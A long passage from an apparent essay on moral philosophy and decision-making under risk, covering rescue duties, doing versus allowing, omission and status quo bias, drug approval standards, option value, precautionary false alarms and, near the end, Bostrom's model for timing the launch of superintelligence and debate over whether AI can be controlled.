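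Suppose the walker would have a duty to give up as much as $50,000 for a rescue that was sure to succeed. With a 10% chance of success, he would then have to give up as much as $5,000, which is more than his clothes cost, and with a one-in-a-million chance, up to 5 cents. A chance of failure therefore weakens the duty without cancelling it. He can only have a duty to try, so he has done what he should if he tries competently and the child dies anyway. The danger to him also matters, and if he had a 20% chance of drowning, it would be acceptable for him to stay on the bank and call for help.

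The rule may seem to ask too much, since there is always another unlikely rescue to attempt. Ten separate 10% chances of saving a child would together require as much of the walker as one certain rescue. Many of Singer's critics think there is a limit to what anyone must give up for strangers, but that limit would apply to certain rescues too, so it doesn't justify refusing to help just because the attempt may fail.

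### Causing harm and allowing it

Helping is harder to justify when it hurts someone else. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying along a narrow track to save five people from the incoming tide. Someone is walking on the track and can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will drown. Yet they think he may leave one person to drown to save five others.

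This suggests that the reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, a view known as the doctrine of doing and allowing. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that the doctrine alone can't explain Foot's case. A driver who ran over the walker would also be actively saving five people, so running over the walker is wrong only if the reasons against causing harm are also stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.

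Warren Quinn gave what may be the best defence of these views in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). He argued that people's bodies and lives belong to them, so they should have the main say over what others do to those bodies and lives. If anyone were allowed to kill us whenever that would save more people, our lives would be resources for whoever could make the best use of them. The five people on the beach have a claim to the driver's help, but not to the walker's life.

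In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with the case of two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so allowing a death can be as bad as causing one, at least when rescue would be easy and the bystander wants the victim dead. The distinction may still matter in other cases, and it seems to matter a great deal in Foot's.

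Governments can face choices like the driver's. Suppose a flood is about to drown 20 people in a town. The council can open a channel to divert the water, but this will drown 3 people in a hamlet that would otherwise stay dry. If causing a death is as bad as failing to prevent ten, the 3 deaths count as 30 and the council should keep the channel closed. If causing a death is only as bad as failing to prevent five, they count as 15 and the council should open it. Quinn's argument explains why the deaths in the hamlet should count for more, but not how much more.

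A vaccine can also kill people who would have been safe. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents all of those deaths but itself kills 5 in 10,000. Nearly all the children it kills would have survived without it, but nobody can tell beforehand who they are. The vaccine halves every child's chance of dying, so every parent has a reason to want it, unlike the people in the hamlet, who have no reason to want the channel.

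MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that improving everyone's prospects is enough. They use a case by Frances Kamm in which a community considers buying an ambulance with a computer that prevents anyone from braking when running over someone in its way would save more people on board. The residents are all equally likely to be patients or pedestrians, so the ambulance might make each of them safer, but using it still seems wrong.

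A supporter of the vaccine could reply that the ambulance driver runs over a particular person whom the driver could have spared. If doctors learned which children the vaccine would kill, they would have to leave those children unvaccinated. The vaccine may be acceptable partly because nobody has to decide whether to kill a known child.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Some philosophers think that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Huemer argues that such prohibitions face problems when people are unsure whether they are breaking them.

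Courts that refuse to convict whenever the defendant might be innocent can never convict anyone. But if the prohibition on punishing innocent people applies only when courts are certain the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply. The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 10% chance of punishing an innocent person.

But small risks add up. Suppose each convicted defendant has a 0.01% chance of being innocent. After about 1,050 convictions, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person is more than 10%. If the threshold applies to the whole series of convictions, a large country can't have criminal courts.

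Applying the threshold to each act separately causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may shoot a murderer, but not someone who has no idea of the danger he is causing. If each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, each shot is below the 10% threshold, so the marksman may shoot them separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%, so he may not kill both with a single bullet, though it is hard to see why the number of bullets should matter.

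Some defenders of thresholds apply them to each possible victim rather than to each act. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither has more than an 8% chance of being an innocent victim. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a just war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier can also end it by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because no inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk.

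Thresholds are also unhelpful when every option exceeds them. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* points out that thresholds can treat more and less wrongful acts alike. Someone forced to choose between a 20% and a 90% chance of killing an innocent person should clearly choose the 20% chance, but a 10% threshold rules out both.

Lee-Stronach thinks absolutists can avoid these problems by limiting how much the good results of a wrongful act can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a theory on which saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. On this theory, an act that is certain to kill an innocent person is never right, but a 1% risk of killing one counts as only −10 and may be worth taking.

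He defends the limit by arguing that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. If people make a whole society happy by torturing a child, their generosity has little or no moral value. This is plausible when the good comes from the wrong itself, but less so in an emergency. An 11% chance of killing one innocent person counts as −110, so this theory would forbid taking that chance to save a billion lives.

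Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. If killing someone is 1,000 times as serious as failing to save someone, nobody may kill one person to save 500. But a measure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone is worth taking if it will save two. This avoids the puzzles about thresholds, but it implies that saving enough lives would justify punishing an innocent person, which Anscombe would never accept.

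### Rights on both sides

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to work out which risks people may impose on one another by starting from the rights of everyone involved. People have a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm without sufficient reason. Within limits, they also have a right to do things that put others at risk, because otherwise they could do almost nothing.

He calls some risks "F-risks", for freedom, because a general ban on them would restrict people too much. Someone with a bad cold may usually go to work, even though a colleague might catch it, and people may drive if they take the precautions that keep the danger under control. All other risks are "W-risks", for well-being, and nobody may impose them without a special justification. Steigleder accepts three:

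1. The people at risk give informed and voluntary consent.
2. More important rights are at stake. In an emergency, a very good chance of saving people might even justify a smaller risk of serious harm to others.
3. The risk is an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone it affects from greater risks. The community must then help those it harms, and those who benefit most should contribute most.

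The vaccine programme could meet the last condition if it lowered every child's risk and looked after the children it injured. The channel would not meet it, because it would certainly drown people in the hamlet and do nothing for them in return. If the channel carried only a small risk for them, the council might open it in an emergency, but could not make a regular practice of doing so.

Driving is an awkward case for Steigleder's theory. He says a careful driver can be sufficiently sure of not hitting a pedestrian, but when millions of people drive carefully, some will still hit someone. He admits the example is controversial. His theory has the advantage of covering inaction too. People have duties to assist one another, and governments must protect their citizens from risks, so a council that leaves people in danger also has to justify its choice.

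### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2021) argue that common views about harm, which treat causing it as much worse than allowing it, imply that the safest course is to do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd, and therefore a reason to revise those views.

The argument depends on distant effects. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which person comes to exist. That person will affect others. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so each extra driver has roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal crash. As the changes spread through later generations, a single trip for milk may cause many deaths and prevent many others.

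The argument can be set out like this:

1. The reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm.
2. They are also stronger than the reasons for bringing about equal benefits.
3. The reasons for bringing about benefits ourselves are no stronger than the reasons for allowing them to happen.
4. Almost anything we do has many distant harms and benefits, and we have no more reason to expect harm from acting than from keeping still.
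5. These distant effects matter more than the effects we can foresee.
6. So we should try to do as little as possible.

Suppose the trip for milk will cause 1,000 distant deaths and prevent 1,000 others, while staying at home will allow 1,000 deaths and let 1,000 other people live. If causing a death counts ten times as much as allowing one, the trip scores −10,000 + 1,000, or −9,000, and staying at home scores −1,000 + 1,000, or zero. The benefit of having milk is too small to make up the difference. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains, staying still might lead to just as much harm, but this doesn't help the case for going, because people would then be allowing the harm instead of causing it.

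James Lenman has suggested that effects nobody can foresee don't matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed cut-off could separate the effects that matter from those that don't, since a chance too small to matter when one life is at stake may matter when a million are.

We can cause harm through other people's choices, though other critics deny it. Someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator is actively involved in the killing, even if the dictator could have bought them elsewhere. We can also cause harm through a long and mysterious chain of causes. If someone presses a button on a magician's box, and millions of hidden mechanisms then kill a member of the audience, the person who pressed it has killed someone.

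A person can also cause harm by keeping still. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a stranger and he lies there until she suffocates, he does more than allow her death. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual. They are not completely sure that their argument requires people to sit motionless, but if it doesn't, they expect it to require something almost as bad, such as never making any plans.

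A better reply may be that the trip to the supermarket makes nobody's prospects worse, since each person is as likely to gain from its distant effects as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because it would also justify the ambulance running someone over. But if the ambulance is wrong because it runs over a particular person it could have spared, that objection doesn't apply to the trip. A constraint against worsening someone's prospects, or against sacrificing a known person, would still protect the walker on Foot's track while allowing the trip.

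MacAskill and Mogensen recommend a different way out of the argument. The fifth step is plausible when an action's foreseeable benefits are small and near-term, but work to prevent an engineered pandemic may have expected benefits as large as the distant harms. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* gives a reason this could make the work permissible. A theory that forbids killing one person to save three can still allow killing one to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger than the harm.

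But this justifies only actions that aim at improving the distant future, so people would have to devote their whole lives to that aim to avoid paralysis. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this conclusion, and add that people who believe in constraints could then no longer object that consequentialism demands too much.

The paralysis argument does not justify a council's decision against building a levee. Councillors who vote against it still drive home from the meeting, and that trip also has distant effects, so anyone who accepts the argument should object to holding the meeting as much as to building the levee.

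### The preference for harm by omission

Psychologists have studied people's reluctance to act when acting could cause harm. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 out of every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. The researchers then asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which people would still give it to their own child.

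Any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, but most people set their limit well below that. Their average limit was about 5 in 10,000. Some said they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine but not for a death from the flu. Ritov and Baron saw this as omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting.

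Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing does not apply to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child. The same child faces both risks, so nobody is sacrificing her for other people. If the parent refuses a vaccine with a death rate of 6 in 10,000, the child is more likely to die and nobody else benefits.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned how common this reluctance is in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). They gave 103 students and 192 other adults similar choices, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal. They argued that flaws in earlier measures had exaggerated people's reluctance, and that people choose whichever option they expect to regret less, which for many is vaccination.

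Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman combined the results of 13 articles, covering 21 samples, in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). They found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If blame ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act would be harsher than one of a harmful omission about 62% of the time.

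The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose worse outcomes to avoid acting.

### The pull of the status quo

People also tend to prefer what they already have, even when keeping it requires some action. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) by giving students different versions of the same questions. In one question, someone has inherited a large sum and must choose among several investments. In some versions of it, much of the money is already in one of the investments, and moving it costs an insignificant amount. Students tended to choose an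 investment more often when it was the status quo.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions. Most members of a large pension fund for American academics had never changed how they divided their contributions, despite large changes in returns. In *Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (2021), Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questionnaire problems with two online groups of just over 300 people each. They found strong support for the bias in three of the four problems.

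*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991), by Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, shows how large the effect can be. It reports a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply while others had frequent power cuts. The survey offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price.

| Customers' present service | Preferred their present service | Preferred the other group's service |
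|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 6%, at a 30% lower price |
| Unreliable | 58% | 6%, at a 30% higher price |

Some customers may have had good reasons for this, such as having already bought equipment that suited their supply. But such reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would make things better. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, they may just be favouring the status quo.

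They applied the test to proposals for raising human intelligence and added a second version. Suppose a chemical in the water will gradually lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment would raise it by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment, to keep intelligence where it is. Years later, the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise unless people reverse the treatment. If they wouldn't reverse it, they seem to think the higher level is better, which is a reason to want the treatment even if there had never been a chemical.

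The reversal test can mislead when someone has already chosen the present amount carefully. Suppose a neighbouring town has a three-metre levee, and a councillor opposes both raising and lowering it. If engineers recently compared the costs and benefits of different heights and settled on three metres, we should expect both changes to look bad. But if they did so eighty years ago and the river has since become more dangerous, the councillor needs a better reason for keeping the levee at that height.

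Making a change can also cost more than it saves. If adding a metre to the levee now would cost 8 units and prevent only 5 units of damage, the town should leave it alone, even if four metres would have been the better height to build originally. Bostrom and Ord discuss transition costs, the risks of change, and the possibility that evolution has already found a good balance. They use the test to identify who needs to give an explanation, and anyone who gives a good one passes.

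### Acting for the sake of acting

Some people make the opposite mistake and act when they should keep still. In *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar, Ritov and colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships.

| What the goalkeeper did | Share of kicks | Share of those kicks saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jumped left | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| Stayed in the centre | 6.3% | 33.3% |
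| Jumped right | 44.4% | 12.6% |

Goalkeepers rarely stayed in the centre, though they were more than twice as likely to save a penalty when they did. Bar-Eli and his colleagues suggest that a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal if he stood still, because jumping is the norm. This fits Connolly and Reb's view that people try to avoid regret, which can make them favour either action or inaction.

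The figures are less conclusive than they look. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 kicks and saved six. At the success rate for jumping, they would have saved two or three. If goalkeepers stayed in the centre more often, kickers would aim for the corners more, and the advantage would shrink. The study is a reason to think that goalkeepers jump too much, but not that they should always stand still.

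Politicians can feel a similar pressure after a disaster, and may be tempted to argue that we must do something, this is something, so we must do this. The television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* mocked this argument. The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if the town needs protection from floods, it shouldn't build a levee that will collapse at the first high water. Someone who argues this way accepts a proposal without comparing it with the alternatives. The perfect solution fallacy involves the same mistake, but leads people to reject a proposal. The first premise can also be false, since the baseline is sometimes the best option.

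### Approving drugs

Patients can die because medicines regulators approve a harmful drug, or because they reject or delay one that would have saved lives. A strong precautionary principle would therefore forbid both approving a drug and withholding it. Regulators have a reason to fear approving a harmful drug more, because the public can often identify its victims but can rarely tell which patients would have been saved by a drug they never received.

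Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared these mistakes in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration. They started from a conventional standard under which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs, but in a trial of the same size it also rejects more good ones.

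An invented example shows why the best approval standard depends on the disease. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, half of which work. For a deadly disease, rejecting a good drug leads to 1,000 deaths and approving a useless one leads to 100. For a milder disease, the numbers are reversed.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug fails | Lives lost, deadly disease | Lives lost, milder disease |
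|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | about 10,100 | about 2,300 |
| 25% | 1.7% | about 2,100 | about 12,600 |

Isakov and her colleagues used data on the harm diseases do in the United States to estimate the best standard for approving drugs for 25 of the most lethal ones. For pancreatic cancer, they calculated that regulators should accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance that a useless drug will pass, but for prostate cancer only a 1.2% to 1.5% chance. By their estimates, the usual 2.5% is far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

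These figures depend on how likely a drug is to work before anyone tests it. If a lenient standard encouraged companies to submit many more useless drugs, the best standard would be stricter than the calculated one. The FDA has faster routes to approval for some drugs that treat serious diseases, so the 2.5% figure doesn't fully describe how it makes decisions.

It is doubtful that a strict standard can be defended on the ground that regulators cause deaths when they approve a bad drug but only allow them when they reject a good one. Companies generally can't sell a new drug without approval, so a regulator who rejects one stops a willing company from treating a willing patient. That is closer to blocking the road to Foot's beach than to failing to drive there. A dying patient may also consent to the risk, which is one of Steigleder's justifications for imposing it. But he requires informed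 consent, and patients can't properly judge the risks of a drug that nobody has tested well.

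## Waiting for better knowledge

A regulator who asks a company for another drug trial is postponing a decision to make a better one. The trial has an end date, and its result will help decide whether patients get the drug. A council that puts off building a levee "until we know more", but asks nobody to find out more, is delaying indefinitely. It has chosen not to build the levee but hasn't admitted it, and status quo bias may keep it from reconsidering for years.

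### What an open choice is worth

The argument for waiting is strongest when a decision can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to the preservation of wild land. People can always dam a wild valley later, but they can't restore the wilderness once it is flooded. If they dam it now, they lose the chance to use what they later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation an extra value, even for a risk-neutral planner.

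This extra value is option value, which people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The economist Jinhua Zhao gives an example. A project costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal probability, and the company will find out which in a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the average income of $10 a year is worth $100, so investing now gains $16 on average.

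If the company waits and learns that the income will be $5, the project is worth only $50 and the company can refuse it. If the income will be $15, the project is worth $150 and the company gains $66. Half of $66, discounted for the year's delay, is $30. The company should therefore wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

The two approaches measure slightly different things, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related. In Zhao's example, Dixit and Pindyck's value is $14, the amount by which waiting is better than investing now. Arrow and Fisher's value is about $15.50, because it compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing, which would be worth about $14.50.

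The option value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that on reasonable assumptions a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But waiting is more dangerous for a town at risk of flooding than for a company, which usually loses only some profit.

### Surveying the river first

Suppose a free survey will show for certain whether a flood is coming. The chance of a flood is 40%, as before, and the council does nothing until the survey ends. If no flood is coming, the town loses nothing. If one is coming and the survey ends in time, the council moves the households and the town loses 40. If the flood arrives first, the town loses 100.

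Let *q* be the chance that a coming flood strikes before the survey ends. The expected loss from waiting is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × [100q + 40(1 − q)] = 16 + 24q

Building the levee now has an expected loss of 27, so waiting is better only if *q* is below about 46%. If the flood can't come before the survey ends, waiting saves 11 units on average. If the survey never ends, any flood comes first, so the expected loss is 40, the same as doing nothing.

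The town isn't safe until the households have moved, so *q* should include the months it takes to move them. If the survey costs 5 units, waiting is better only if *q* is below 25%.

A delay is hard to justify unless someone will learn something in the meantime. The council needs a survey that is funded and under way, with a date for its result. Otherwise, it will be in the same position next year, after another year exposed to the river.

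The survey must also be able to change the council's choice. Suppose it can only move the estimate from 40% to either 30% or 50%. The levee is the best option at both figures, so the council will build it whatever the survey finds. Waiting then has an expected loss of 27 + 22*q*, which is never lower than the expected loss from building now. Before asking for a more exact figure, officials should therefore check whether any figure they might get would change their decision.

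The survey doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it has a two-thirds chance of lowering the estimate to 15% and a one-third chance of raising it to 90%, the council will do nothing in the first case and move the households in the second. If there is no danger of a flood while the council waits, its expected loss falls from 27 to about 23.

Even a useful survey isn't worth waiting for if the harm is likely to arrive first. A delay that was sensible at the start can therefore become a mistake. If the engineers ask for a second extension while the river is rising, the council should recalculate *q* before deciding.

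### Spending and damage that can't be undone

Waiting makes more sense when spending is irreversible. The council can't recover the 15 units once it has built the levee, so it has a reason to find out first whether the town needs one. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as an example of investments that owners can't easily convert to another use.

The risk of irreversible damage is a reason to act when waiting would allow the damage to happen. If a government restricts a pollutant and later learns that it was harmless, it can lift the restriction. If it allows the pollution to continue and an ecosystem collapses, better information will come too late. In Arrow and Fisher's valley, the irreversible damage came from development, so keeping options open meant leaving the land alone. When pollution is already under way, keeping options open means intervening. Option value therefore favours whichever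 choice leaves more possibilities open, which isn't always the one that involves doing less.

Many decisions carry risks whether or not we act. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions may build equipment it turns out not to need, but if it doesn't cut them, it may cause warming it can't reverse. A complete argument for either choice compares the sizes of both risks.

A temporary measure can sometimes reduce the conflict. Suppose the council can rent flood barriers for 4 units while the survey runs, and the barriers would limit the damage from an early flood to 60. The expected loss is then 20 + 8*q*.

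| Chance that a coming flood arrives before the survey ends | Wait without protection | Wait behind rented barriers | Build the levee now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4 | 20.8 | 27 |
| 50% | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| 90% | 37.6 | 27.2 | 27 |

Waiting is better than building the levee as long as *q* is below about 88% with the barriers, compared with 46% without them. The barriers would be a poor permanent defence, but they protect the town while it learns more and commit it to very little.

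### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments and companies have responded to signs of danger. Most of its cases are "false negatives", in which nobody took preventive action despite early warnings.

One case is leaded petrol. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that adding lead to petrol would probably harm people's health. The industry chose lead, although an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts judged it cleaner. For several decades, the industry or scientists it sponsored did almost all the research. Emissions peaked in the mid-1970s, at about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. When countries phased out leaded petrol, lead levels in children's blood fell quickly.

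Waiting would have been wise in 1925 if it had meant studying leaded petrol before selling it to drivers. Once the petrol was on sale, waiting meant more exposure to lead, and because there was so little independent research, it produced little of the knowledge that might have justified the delay.

In 1956, officials in Minamata, Japan, identified a severe disease among people who ate fish from the bay and attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The government didn't stop the pollution or ban people from eating the fish. It accepted that methylmercury was the cause only after the company, Chisso, ended the process responsible in 1968. Knowing the exact chemical would have helped doctors, but people already had good reason to avoid the fish. By September 2011, Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients.

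One of the twelve lessons from the first volume, published in 2001, is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. This resembles Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Another lesson is to pay for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, which makes waiting useful.

These cases show that delay can be disastrous, but we can't tell from them how often warnings turn out to be right. The agency's editors and advisers chose them, and a collection of ignored warnings naturally contains many that people should have acted on. To judge how readily governments should act, we also need to know about the warnings that were wrong.

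### Counting false alarms

The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as overreactions.

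They then checked each case against the scientific evidence, looking first for reviews by international bodies, then by national ones, and finally for journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale) that the risk was not real.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still too uncertain to decide. Most of the others failed the definition for different reasons. For example, no regulator had acted on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Only four cases qualified:

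- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

Hansen and Tickner conclude that people's fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study is good evidence that critics of regulation often choose bad examples. But it doesn't show that regulators overreact only 4 times in 88, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, not a sample of regulations. A few authors supplied most of the cases, and the list leaves out needless rules that nobody wrote about. The false negatives in the agency's volumes aren't a random sample either, so comparing the two collections can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

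The definition of a false alarm also excludes rules that address a real risk but cost far more than they save. It excludes undecided cases too, though some may eventually prove harmless.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier publication of the same count classed many uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He thought these criteria might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

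Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a smaller study, a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University on 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Mazur took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had listed them before much of the evidence was in. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

Mazur found a much higher share of false alarms than Hansen and Tickner did, but Mazur counted warnings, while they counted regulations. Both results can be right if regulators ignore many false warnings. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference.

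Acting on warnings would often be justified even if 13 in 31 were false alarms. If 58% of warnings are valid, as in Mazur's list, a precaution that prevents the whole harm is worth taking on average when the harm would cost more than about 1.7 times as much as the precaution. That figure depends on the share of valid warnings, which 31 old cases are too few to establish for new technologies.

The swine flu case may be a medical equivalent of a council's rented barriers. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and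 the flu epidemic never came.

One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The government would still have spent the money on production, but it would have postponed injecting people, which nobody could reverse. The committee never properly discussed the idea. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed it during a break and rejected it because they feared that people would die while the vaccine was on its way.

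That was a serious reason, because in the 1957 epidemic doctors gave only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. In terms of the survey example, the officials thought *q* was high. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight it isn't obvious that mass vaccination was the wrong decision. But two studies, one on volunteers and one on monkeys, had suggested that the virus was mild, so there was at least a case for openly comparing the stockpile with immediate vaccination.

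### When waiting costs lives every day

The council's delay does no harm unless the flood comes early. Other delays do harm steadily, such as postponing a risky operation while a disease gets worse. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this comparison to AI far more capable than people. In reply to calls for a permanent ban, he points out that about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

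In his basic model, people have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would provide medicine that raises this to 1,400 years, and a failed one would kill everyone at once. He counts only people who are alive today. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching immediately gives them longer lives on average than never launching when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

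Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the chance of failure is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in his model is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but this gain is roughly cancelled because about 2.5% of people would die during that year and lose an 81% chance of a very long life.

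Slower research can make waiting pointless. If the risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. But if people also value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after a successful launch would be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

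A later version of the model includes safety tests. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before wide use, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. He also warns that a pause could come too early, drive the work underground, or become permanent because people might postpone the launch each time the date arrived.

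In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers also questioned Bostrom's decision to count only existing people, and he replied in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he does not claim this is the correct view. Whom to count makes a large difference. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worth it to reduce the risk of extinction.

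Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only his own life, while whoever launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that old or ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young, healthy people. The launch date that is best on average for everyone alive can therefore be one that many of them would have good reason to refuse.

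## Concluding that a problem cannot be solved

A futility claim is a claim that no available action would change the outcome. People who delay a decision to learn more don't make this claim, because they still think something might help. If the flood town's council believes that no measure can protect the town, it has no reason to survey the river, rent barriers or build a levee.

Some problems cannot be solved, but people often conclude that a problem is unsolvable when they have shown something weaker, such as that nobody has found a complete solution yet.

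### Four meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says "we cannot do it" may mean any of these:

| Meaning | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof rules it out | Using only a compass and straightedge to draw a square with exactly the area of a given circle | Dropping one of the proof's assumptions, such as the choice of tools |
| The laws of nature rule it out | Building a perpetual motion machine | Nothing, if physicists have the laws right |
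| Nobody knows how | Flying to the Moon, in 1900 | Finding one method that works |
| Nobody is willing | Moving a town whose residents refuse to leave | Persuading enough of them |

A proof or a law of nature can justify giving up for good. Ignorance and unwillingness are weaker reasons, because both can change.

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms or just "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had always meant the latter. He also warned against declaring too quickly that nobody can build a friendly AI. That is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compared the claim to saying that people can't build a flying machine or get useful energy from nuclear reactions.

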